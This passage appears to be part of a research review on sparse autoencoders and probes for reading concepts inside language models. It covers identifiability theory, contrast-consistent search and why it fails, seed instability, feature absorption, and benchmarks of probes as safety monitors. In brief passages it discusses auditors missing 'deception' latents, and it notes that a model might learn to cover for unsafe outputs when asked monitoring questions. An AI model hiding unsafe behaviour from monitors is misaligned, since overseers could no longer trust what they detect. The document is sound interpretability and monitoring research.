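Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. Since z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from u₁ and u₂, any process that makes images from the first pair can be rewritten to make the same images from the second. Yet the two pairs are thoroughly mixed, because a change in z₁ alters both u₁ and u₂. Someone who sees only the images has no reason to prefer either pair. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors, whether or not they follow a bell curve. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, which would be enough for simple supervised methods to converge on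 the right answer.

The task may still be possible in practice if real data has structure that a method can exploit. The method must then favour certain solutions, and those solutions must be correct for that data. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, the training settings and the random seed (the number that fixes a network's starting weights) mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they could not tell which models had turned out well.

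### When sparse coding has a unique answer

SAEs assume sparsity. If z₁ and z₂ are each zero most of the time, nearly all the points away from the origin on a graph of z₁ against z₂ lie on one of the two axes. Describing one of these points takes a single nonzero number with z₁ and z₂, but two with the mixtures u₁ and u₂, because the axes of the mixtures are turned by 45 degrees. A search for the sparsest description will therefore pick z₁ and z₂.

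Mathematicians have proved several theorems of this kind for larger dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a recent one, assuming that a model builds every activation x from a fixed set of M "atomic" features, with at most K present at once. That is, x = Az, where the columns of A are the features' directions and z has at most K nonzero entries, all positive.

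They also need every combination of up to 2K directions to stay well away from cancelling out. The number is 2K because if two different lists z and z′ gave the same activation, then A(z − z′) would be 0, and z − z′ can have up to 2K nonzero entries. The three arrows in the earlier worked example meet this condition for K = 1, since no two of them cancel, but not for K = 2, since all three add up to zero. Finally, every set of K features has to occur together somewhere in the inputs, at sufficiently varied strengths.

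If all these conditions hold, any dictionary of the same size and sparsity that reproduces the activations exactly contains the same features, possibly in a different order. No dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer features per activation, and a smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many for some activations.

Language models could break these assumptions in several ways. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the linear representation hypothesis is false for some models if it is meant to cover every concept. Some combinations of features also cannot occur. For example, a word cannot be "lion" without beginning with L. And nobody knows M or K for a real model.

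Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem applies to the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding up about 60 directions at a time from a known list. When the list had 3,072 directions, the directions a TopK SAE learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). With 12,288 directions, the similarity was 0.18. A slower method recovered nearly all the directions from the same kind of data, so the activations did contain enough information.

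### Contrast-consistent search

A search can also use logic instead of sparsity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to recover the knowledge in a model even when its output is false, for instance because it has learned to repeat a common misconception. Labels might not help with questions that people can't answer, so CCS relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to follow this rule.

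CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It records the model's activations for both versions. All the x⁺ texts end in "Yes" and all the x⁻ texts in "No", which would be very easy to detect, so CCS subtracts the average activation of each group. It then trains a linear probe to assign each text a probability p of being true, by minimising

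(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term rewards confidence.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
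| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers. CCS can therefore sort the questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When prompts to one of the models, UnifiedQA, began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found something the misleading prompt did not affect.

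### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions, whether or not it relates to truth. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others. The property could be, for example, containing the letter k. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the consistency term is (h − h)² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. A probe that detects only the letter k can therefore reach the lowest possible loss.

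Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be changed to sort the questions into any two groups. Wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen grouping, both of its probabilities are replaced by one minus their value. The new probe has exactly the same loss, given a small correction that makes the loss treat "yes" and "no" alike.

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to compute h from the activations, or training might never find one that does. So Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each of a set of film reviews. They then looked for a direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is chance. The simpler methods had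 mostly learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random seed, had too, some with 100% accuracy.

A real dataset is unlikely to contain anything like that, so in another experiment the prompt included a character's opinion, for example "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.) In a subtler version, Alice's opinion of the text had to be inferred from examples in which she classified texts correctly unless they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right one.

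Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information was in the activations, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it over a more prominent feature. One of the simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the data vary most. PCA ignores consistency, yet it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. The logical rule that inspired CCS therefore seems to have had little effect on what it found.

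Better rules may not solve this. To predict text from the internet, a model has to keep track of what various people believe, including political groups and the followers of different superstitions. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. An extra consistency test could rule out "Banana", but would be less likely to rule out Alice.

Later work supports this worry. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features before running CCS, noting that once "Yes" and "No" are removed, the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. The prompt specified which of the two to predict,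 but most methods found political leaning whichever one it specified. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a simpler failure. In its test, an invented person's favourite poems are those that mention the sun, and a method based on mutual consistency has to work out which of two poems is better. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects the quality of a poem with the sun.

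### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE avoids part of this problem because it returns all its latents, so researchers can choose later which one to treat as "the truth". But the same ambiguity applies to what the latents should be. One way to measure it is to train the SAE twice and compare the latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. In SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the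 latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some unmatched latents were noise, but others had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. An auditor who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that would appear with another seed. Larger SAEs overlapped less across seeds. Longer training increased the overlap, and older ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones.

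How much this matters depends on what the unstable latents do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing the unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

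Individual unstable latents pointed in different directions across runs, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space. This suggests that the SAEs detect real structure there and divide it up arbitrarily, much as two people in the example of z and u could agree on the plane and disagree about the axes.

These results are reassuring about average text but less so about rare dangers, because a latent that is active once in a million tokens can hardly affect an average, even if it has a large effect on that one token.

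### Absorption

A latent with a clear meaning can also fail to respond to some examples of that meaning. Paulo and Belrose mention a case from Chanin and colleagues' work on latents for the first letter of a word. If an SAE has one latent for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion", the general latent may stay inactive on "lion". This effect is called *feature absorption* because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

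Rewarding sparsity leads to absorption. Let a and b be orthogonal unit vectors, where a is the direction for "starts with L" and b is the direction for "lion". The activation for "lion" is a + b. An SAE with separate latents for a and b needs both at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. If the "lion" latent points along a + b, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself at strength √2. This reduces the penalty from 2 to about 1.41 and the number of active latents from two to one. Because "lion" always starts with L, the merged latent causes no errors elsewhere.

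The usual method of naming latents would not reveal the gap, because the texts that activate the general latent all start with L, so a description based on them looks right. In a safety audit, a "deception" latent could similarly be inactive on one kind of deception that has its own latent, and an auditor who watched only the general latent would miss it. Sharkey and colleagues take absorption as a sign that sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability when training optimizes strongly enough for it.

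### Rare concepts

Other concepts get no latent. Templeton and colleagues checked how many concepts in certain families their SAEs covered in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it, took the five most active latents, had Sonnet describe them, and asked a person whether any description was specific to that concept. Sonnet could list every borough of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

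Frequency explained much of the difference. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have a latent if its name was common in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having one when its name's frequency was slightly below one over the number of working latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents, since the rest were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Its threshold was therefore somewhat less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working latents.

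An SAE may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, it could represent New York City as a combination of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". But someone reading through the dictionary would see two unremarkable entries and would have to think of combining them.

### Two replies from 2026

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that much of this instability is expected when SAEs are too small. Under their "recovery principle", an SAE with m latents recovers the most common atomic features first. It is guaranteed to find any feature whose frequency is at least a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features ranked below the m-th. Two small SAEs can therefore differ in many latents but still share a core of latents, which grows as the SAEs get larger.

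They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA on the same collections.

The theory also predicts that larger SAEs will recover general features that medium-sized ones have lost. One latent in the smallest SAE was active on 96% of the examples for the prefix "ab" and on similar shares for other prefixes beginning with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent was active on only 24% of the "ab" examples, because a separate latent was active on most of them instead. With 131,072 latents, the share was 95% again. The problem also disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed more active latents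 at a time, so too strict a limit may have caused it.

The guarantee needs several assumptions on top of sparsity and linearity. The SAE must use roughly the right number of active latents and come close to the lowest possible loss. Each feature must sometimes occur without each of the others. For features like "lion" that always come with a more general one, a separate theorem drops this last condition, but requires that the specific feature is sometimes *stronger* than the general one. The reason is visible in the identity

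s·a + t·b = (s − t)·a + t·(a + b),

where s and t are the strengths of the general and the specific feature. If s equals t, the general latent can drop to zero, which is absorption. If t is sometimes larger than s, the same trick would need a negative amount of a, and an SAE has no negative amounts. Nobody has shown that features in language models generally behave like this.

The guarantee also covers relatively few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the SAE's size, m, so an SAE 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many. In simulations, the SAEs did much better than the guarantee.

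Choi and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the encoder, which must estimate the whole sparse list in one step. This is why the SAE in the earlier worked example recovered only half of each concept when two occurred together. Their method, ConSDL, searches step by step for the best sparse list for each activation. It then corrects the shrinkage caused by the penalty and discourages similar directions among latents that are active together. On two language models and two image models, the average similarity between dictionaries from different seeds was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six kinds of SAE but only 2% higher than the best of them. The amounts assigned to each latent improved more, by 13% over the best SAE. All four models were small, with activations of 768 numbers, and the method takes more computation to train.

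ConSDL still assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. Agreement between seeds also does not prove that the model uses the directions found, although agreement was closely correlated with recovering the true directions in artificial data. In one test, leaving out the rule against similar directions made the dictionaries agree more, partly because thousands of their entries were near-duplicates.

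### Completeness

These replies make it more plausible that a model has a definite set of features and that better methods can find many of them, but they don't provide the complete list that enumerative safety would need. Under the recovery principle, an SAE recovers the most common features first, so the features it misses will tend to be rare. Training several SAEs and pooling their latents would catch features that one seed missed, but not a concept missing from the training text, as in the sleeper-agent case. Agreement between SAEs is therefore evidence that the features they share are real, but very weak evidence of how many are missing. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activation space, without claiming that it is exhaustive.

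### What labels settle

Labels remove the ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, since even a few examples labelled with z₁ would distinguish it from u₁. But they do so only to the extent that the examples separate the concept from whatever correlates with it. Otherwise a probe may learn a correlate instead, such as how probable the text is, which was correlated with truth in Marks and Tegmark's data. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating a probe's direction only as a hypothesis and testing it further, for example by intervening on the model.

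Good labels may not exist for a concept like "what the model knows". People can label what they believe to be true, but on ordinary questions a capable model's knowledge mostly matches those beliefs. A probe trained on such questions could learn to track human opinion instead, and this would be noticeable only where the model knows better than people do. Farquhar and colleagues say there is currently no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, and they leave open whether this is a bigger obstacle than the one facing unsupervised methods.

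Canavan and colleagues also tested the common hope that a probe trained on easy questions will work on hard ones. They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to their harder datasets. Like the unsupervised methods, the probe did significantly worse when the data contained misleading features. Combining the two approaches helped only sometimes.

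## Benchmarks on concepts named in advance

When labelled examples of a concept exist, researchers can score supervised and unsupervised methods on the same task. Usually they train one classifier on a model's raw activations and another on SAE latents, then compare the two on new examples. Both classifiers learn from labels, but the SAE is trained without them, so the comparison tests whether its latents are a better input for a classifier than the raw activations. Other tests compare how well a latent and a supervised direction steer the model.

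These tests are only indirect evidence about unknown dangers. But if an SAE has no good latent for harmful requests, which are common and well understood, we have less reason to trust that it has one for a danger nobody has thought of.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison of classifiers. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models.

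Each probe used only the activation for the last token of the text. To build an SAE probe, the researchers calculated each latent's average over the positive training examples and its average over the negative ones, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They tried five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

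With this many methods and datasets, an SAE probe is bound to score best on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who can't see the test results, and who trains every available method and keeps the one with the best AUC on a validation set (labelled examples held back from training). They did this with the five baselines alone, then again with SAE probes added. The change in test AUC measures the benefit of adding SAE probes.

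With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help little in such easy conditions, so they made the task harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What they varied | What they compared | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
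| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one SAE probe | Lower average AUC |
| Changed text | 8 datasets with a new language, altered names or harder examples | Logistic regression and one SAE probe | Often worse |

When labels are wrong or the text changes, validation performance no longer predicts test performance well, so they compared fixed methods in those cases. They also repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where SAE probes again had no advantage.

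One of the latents shows how an SAE probe can fail when the text changes. The task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room", and this latent alone reached an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate that its activity depends on the language.

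Irrelevant latents explain less of the problem. A language model ranked the latents in three of the failing probes by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. For two of the probes, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the changed text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the change of text had lowered it.

Newer SAE designs did not help much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The later designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

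### What an SAE can lose and gain

An SAE calculates its latents z from the activation x, so any classifier of z can be turned into a classifier of x by calculating z first. The best possible classifier of activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier of latents, and it is better if the SAE has discarded relevant information. The same is true for the reconstruction x̂. Consistent with this explanation, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved when the SAE allowed more active latents per token and when the probe used more latents.

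The argument applies to the best possible classifier, though, and a linear probe can do worse. In some of the toy networks trained by Elhage and colleagues, two features were stored in opposite directions, d and −d. A weighted sum that rises for one of these features must fall for the other, so no linear probe can detect "at least one of the two". If an SAE has a latent for each feature, the sum of the two latents can detect it. But decision trees and neural networks can also learn such a rule from the raw activations, and Kantamneni and colleagues included both as baselines.

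The better argument for SAEs is that labels may be scarce. With few examples, training cannot reliably find the best possible classifier, so the result depends on which classifier it does find. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. If there are fewer examples than that, some weighted sum will almost always separate the positive examples from the negative ones perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore not evidence that the probe has found the concept.

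Suppose that one latent in a dictionary of 131,072 is active exactly when the concept is present. An unrelated latent matches n labels, half of them positive, with a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. With 10 examples, up to 128 unrelated latents would match by chance on average. With 30 examples, that number falls to about 0.0001, so 30 labels could be enough to identify the right latent. Searching only the SAE's dictionary would therefore greatly reduce the amount of labelled data needed.

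This only works if the dictionary has a clean latent for the concept and the other latents are unrelated to it. If all the harmful examples in a dataset are instructions and some of the harmless ones are questions, a latent for question marks will separate them quite well, and more examples from the same source won't reveal the problem. Concepts like harmful intent may also have no single latent.

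An earlier success that Kantamneni and colleagues mention does meet these conditions. Researchers wanted to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and had little labelled data. Removing SAE latents worked better than the baselines. Regular expressions look very different from other text, so an SAE can easily learn latents specific to them.

SAE probes showed no such advantage on average across the 113 datasets, even with very few examples. The selection procedure often chose them there, but mainly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might improve probes only mildly. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against SAEs as a classification tool than against the concepts in the dictionary.

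### Harmful requests in disguise

In a study published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a single concept, harmful requests, in more depth. They wanted a classifier that would still work on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. They expected SAEs to do well because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a *dense* probe, which uses every number in the activation.

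The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary requests from another. To make the task harder, the researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, many of which asked the model to play a role. They also made some requests harmless by adding an instruction such as "How many words are in the following text". A request counted as harmful if its intent was harmful, whether or not the model would refuse it.

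The researchers used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different collections, including one of prompts that look toxic but aren't. The training set used four jailbreaks and two harmless instructions, and the out-of-distribution set used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions. When similar jailbreaks differed in strength, the researchers put the weaker ones in the training set so that the probe would be tested on stronger ones.

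The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. No single latent came close overall, and the best one could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 latents fit the training data and were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution examples, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

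Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were unsuited to the task. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on web text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's own replies. The researchers trained new SAEs and fine-tuned existing ones on real chats, with similar results. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. Adding the study's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

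They also measured how much information the SAE lost by training dense probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original SAE, the probes' scores fell by 0.0018 on new in-distribution examples and by 0.048 on out-of-distribution examples. With a fine-tuned SAE, they fell by 0.0024 and 0.039. The lost information was almost redundant on in-distribution examples but mattered on out-of-distribution ones, so a researcher who tested only the former would have concluded that the SAE had kept everything relevant.

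Lost information doesn't fully explain why small sets of latents did badly. With thousands of training examples, neither kind of probe had much trouble with random noise, so the difference must lie in which patterns each one relied on. Smith and colleagues consider several reasons:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. It may depend on many things, including the values of whoever wrote the labels. But then it is surprising that a single direction worked so well on new data.
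- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or may have no latents for some of them.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns just as neatly as real ones. A probe with few latents would then have no reason to prefer the real ones.

They guess that more than one of these is true. Better training could help if the SAE learned the concepts badly, but the other two would be problems even for a perfect SAE. The last one also weakens the original reason for expecting SAEs to generalise well, since a latent for question marks is as sparse and as easy to interpret as a latent for violence.

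The researchers used SAE latents to clean up the data, which may have helped the dense probe. That probe scored 0.999, so the SAE could at best have tied it. The study is therefore better evidence that a linear probe can be enough for an important safety task than that SAEs would lose on a harder one.

### Reading the whole text

A probe on the last token can miss something that is clearest in the middle of a long message. Anthropic's *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (2024) tried *max-pooling*, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and trained a classifier on these maxima. On an artificial dataset about biological weapons, SAE classifiers performed slightly better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

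Max-pooling works much better on latents than on neurons. In the earlier worked example with three concepts, suppose one token of a text carries concept 1, with activation (2, 0), and another carries concept 3, with activation (−1, −1.73). The maximum of each neuron over the two tokens is (2, 0), the same as if concept 3 were absent. The latents are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2), with maxima (2, 0, 2), so both concepts can still be detected. Anthropic's baseline also max-pooled neurons, so it may have been too weak.

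Kantamneni and colleagues checked this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and max-pooling raised this to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baselines a way to read the whole text as well. Their *attention probe* learns a direction q that decides how much each token counts and a direction v that scores the tokens:

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = e^(x_t · q) / Σ_s e^(x_s · q).

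Here x_t is the activation for token t, and the weights a_t add up to 1. When both the SAE probes and the probes without SAEs could choose between the last token and the whole text, the SAE probes did better on only 8.7% of datasets. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from using more of the text, which a probe can do without an SAE.

Tillman and Mossing report a better result for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). They worked at OpenAI and used a version of GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with about half a million latents on 136 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on chats. Their tasks were to detect wrong answers to factual questions, positive film reviews, and harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages. After max-pooling, they kept the 1,000 latents that differed most between the two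 classes.

With enough training data, these SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers. With few examples, they did worse on film reviews, apparently because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise. A probe with only 10 latents was competitive in the most favourable case, which was detecting harassment with plenty of labels. Max-pooling the raw activations made ordinary probes worse, as the worked example suggests. But Tillman and Mossing did not test attention probes, so some of the SAE's advantage may again have come from using the whole text.

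They also tested how well the probes for harassment and violence transferred from English to other languages and between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary probes that scored equally well on data like their training data. This agrees with the French living room result and the DeepMind study, although the model, SAE and pooling method were all different.

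The most effective method in their comparison, *prompted probing*, needs no SAE. It adds a question to the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trains a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question. The question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probing needed the fewest labels and did at least as well as ordinary probes on new kinds of data. It was also much better than the model's own yes-or-no answer at recognising wrong factual answers.

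Asking the model a monitoring question takes extra computation and depends partly on the model's cooperation. Tillman and Mossing point out that a model might learn to cover for unsafe outputs when asked about them, so the question itself could trigger this behaviour. They saw no sign of this in their experiments. A probe that reads activations the model has already computed gives the model no such cue, whether or not the probe uses an SAE. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation did about as well as their best methods or slightly better.

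### AxBench

The datasets in these studies cover at most a hundred or so concepts, which the researchers chose themselves. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is meant to work for any concept someone can describe. A language model writes the labelled examples from a list of concept descriptions. The benchmark covers detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer.

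For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-4o mini answers ordinary instructions and includes the concept in its answers. Negative examples are answers without the concept. The training set has 144 examples. The test set also has difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, this could be a text about a bank that lends money. A detector's score for a text is its highest score on any token.

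To test steering, the researchers steer the model while it answers an instruction unrelated to the concept, and have a language model judge the answer. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and writing fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer that does nothing but repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" gets nothing, however often it mentions the bridge. This matters because strong steering easily ruins a model's writing. For each concept, the researchers use half of ten instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score it.

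Simple supervised directions, such as the difference of means, did best at detection. Prompting the model to include the concept did best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive and did worse than the difference of means at both tasks.

These results depend on both the dictionary and its labels. The 500 concepts were automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and the benchmark tested each latent on the concept in its description. If the description was wrong, the SAE scored poorly even if the latent tracked some other concept perfectly. This is a fair test for people who search a dictionary by description, because a mislabelled latent is no use to them, but it is a less fair test of what the SAE learned.

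### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. As a substitute, Wu and colleagues build dictionaries as large as an SAE's in which every entry comes from labelled examples, a method they call *supervised dictionary learning*. One dictionary contains a difference of means for each concept. The other uses a new method, ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction w per concept for both detection and steering. The strength of the concept at a token is ReLU(x · w), as in a probe, and adding w to the activations should make the model write text that contains the concept.

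ReFT-r1 was competitive at both detection and steering, and it was the only method of editing activations that came near fine-tuning and prompting at steering. Supervised directions worked in the same layers the SAEs used, so a large part of the SAEs' problem must lie in their directions or the descriptions of those directions, rather than in the choice of layer or the assumption that the model stores concepts as directions.

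Supervised dictionaries are also cheap. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent, and 10,000 concepts would cost under $90. Both kinds of dictionary need a language model, either to describe the entries that already exist in an SAE or to write the examples used to make the entries in a supervised dictionary.

The supervised dictionary still needs a list of concepts. In AxBench, thousands of candidate concepts came from an SAE, a language model described them in words, and supervised training then found better directions for them than the SAE's own. This makes the benchmark a large-scale example of discovery followed by a probe. AxBench tests only the last step, so its low scores for SAEs do not show that other methods would have produced a better list.

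### DeepMind changes course

Along with their study of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving a lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs, in which they had invested heavily. They wrote that their own results were "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They were persuaded by similar conclusions from other groups on other tasks, including Kantamneni and colleagues on classification, Wu and colleagues on steering, and a project that tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The few clear successes, such as the one with regular expressions, mostly came from niche or contrived settings.

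They reasoned that any single failure might be due to a badly chosen task, since nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs. But if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks on which they beat simpler methods should not be so hard to find. They thought the field had put too much into SAEs, hoping to transform interpretability as a whole. They planned to work on other things, such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

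After the decision, the DeepMind team kept SAEs as a tool, expected them to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and encouraged others to study why they fail. It advised against more work on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, because improvements there had not led to better results on practical tasks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the change as part of a wider move away from reverse-engineering whole models. DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues presented it on Neuronpedia's blog in January 2026, in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*.

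### Choosing better latents for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on automatic descriptions. A latent that responds to a concept does not necessarily cause the model to write about it. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research publication, researchers describe ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. Only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt.

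Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with human labels. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the share of each post's tokens on which each latent was active. A latent "predicted" a tag, such as "baseball", for a post if that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair by precision (the share of predicted posts that had the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that the latent predicted), with a correction for how common the tag was.

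They then used a score that Arad and colleagues proposed in 2025 to discard latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs. Finally, they chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

Latents selected in this way steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, had in AxBench. They were still worse than prompting. Selecting latents by human labels alone, without the score for effects on output, also found ones that made the model write about the tag. SAEs with many active latents per token could work as well as sparser ones, contrary to some earlier evidence.

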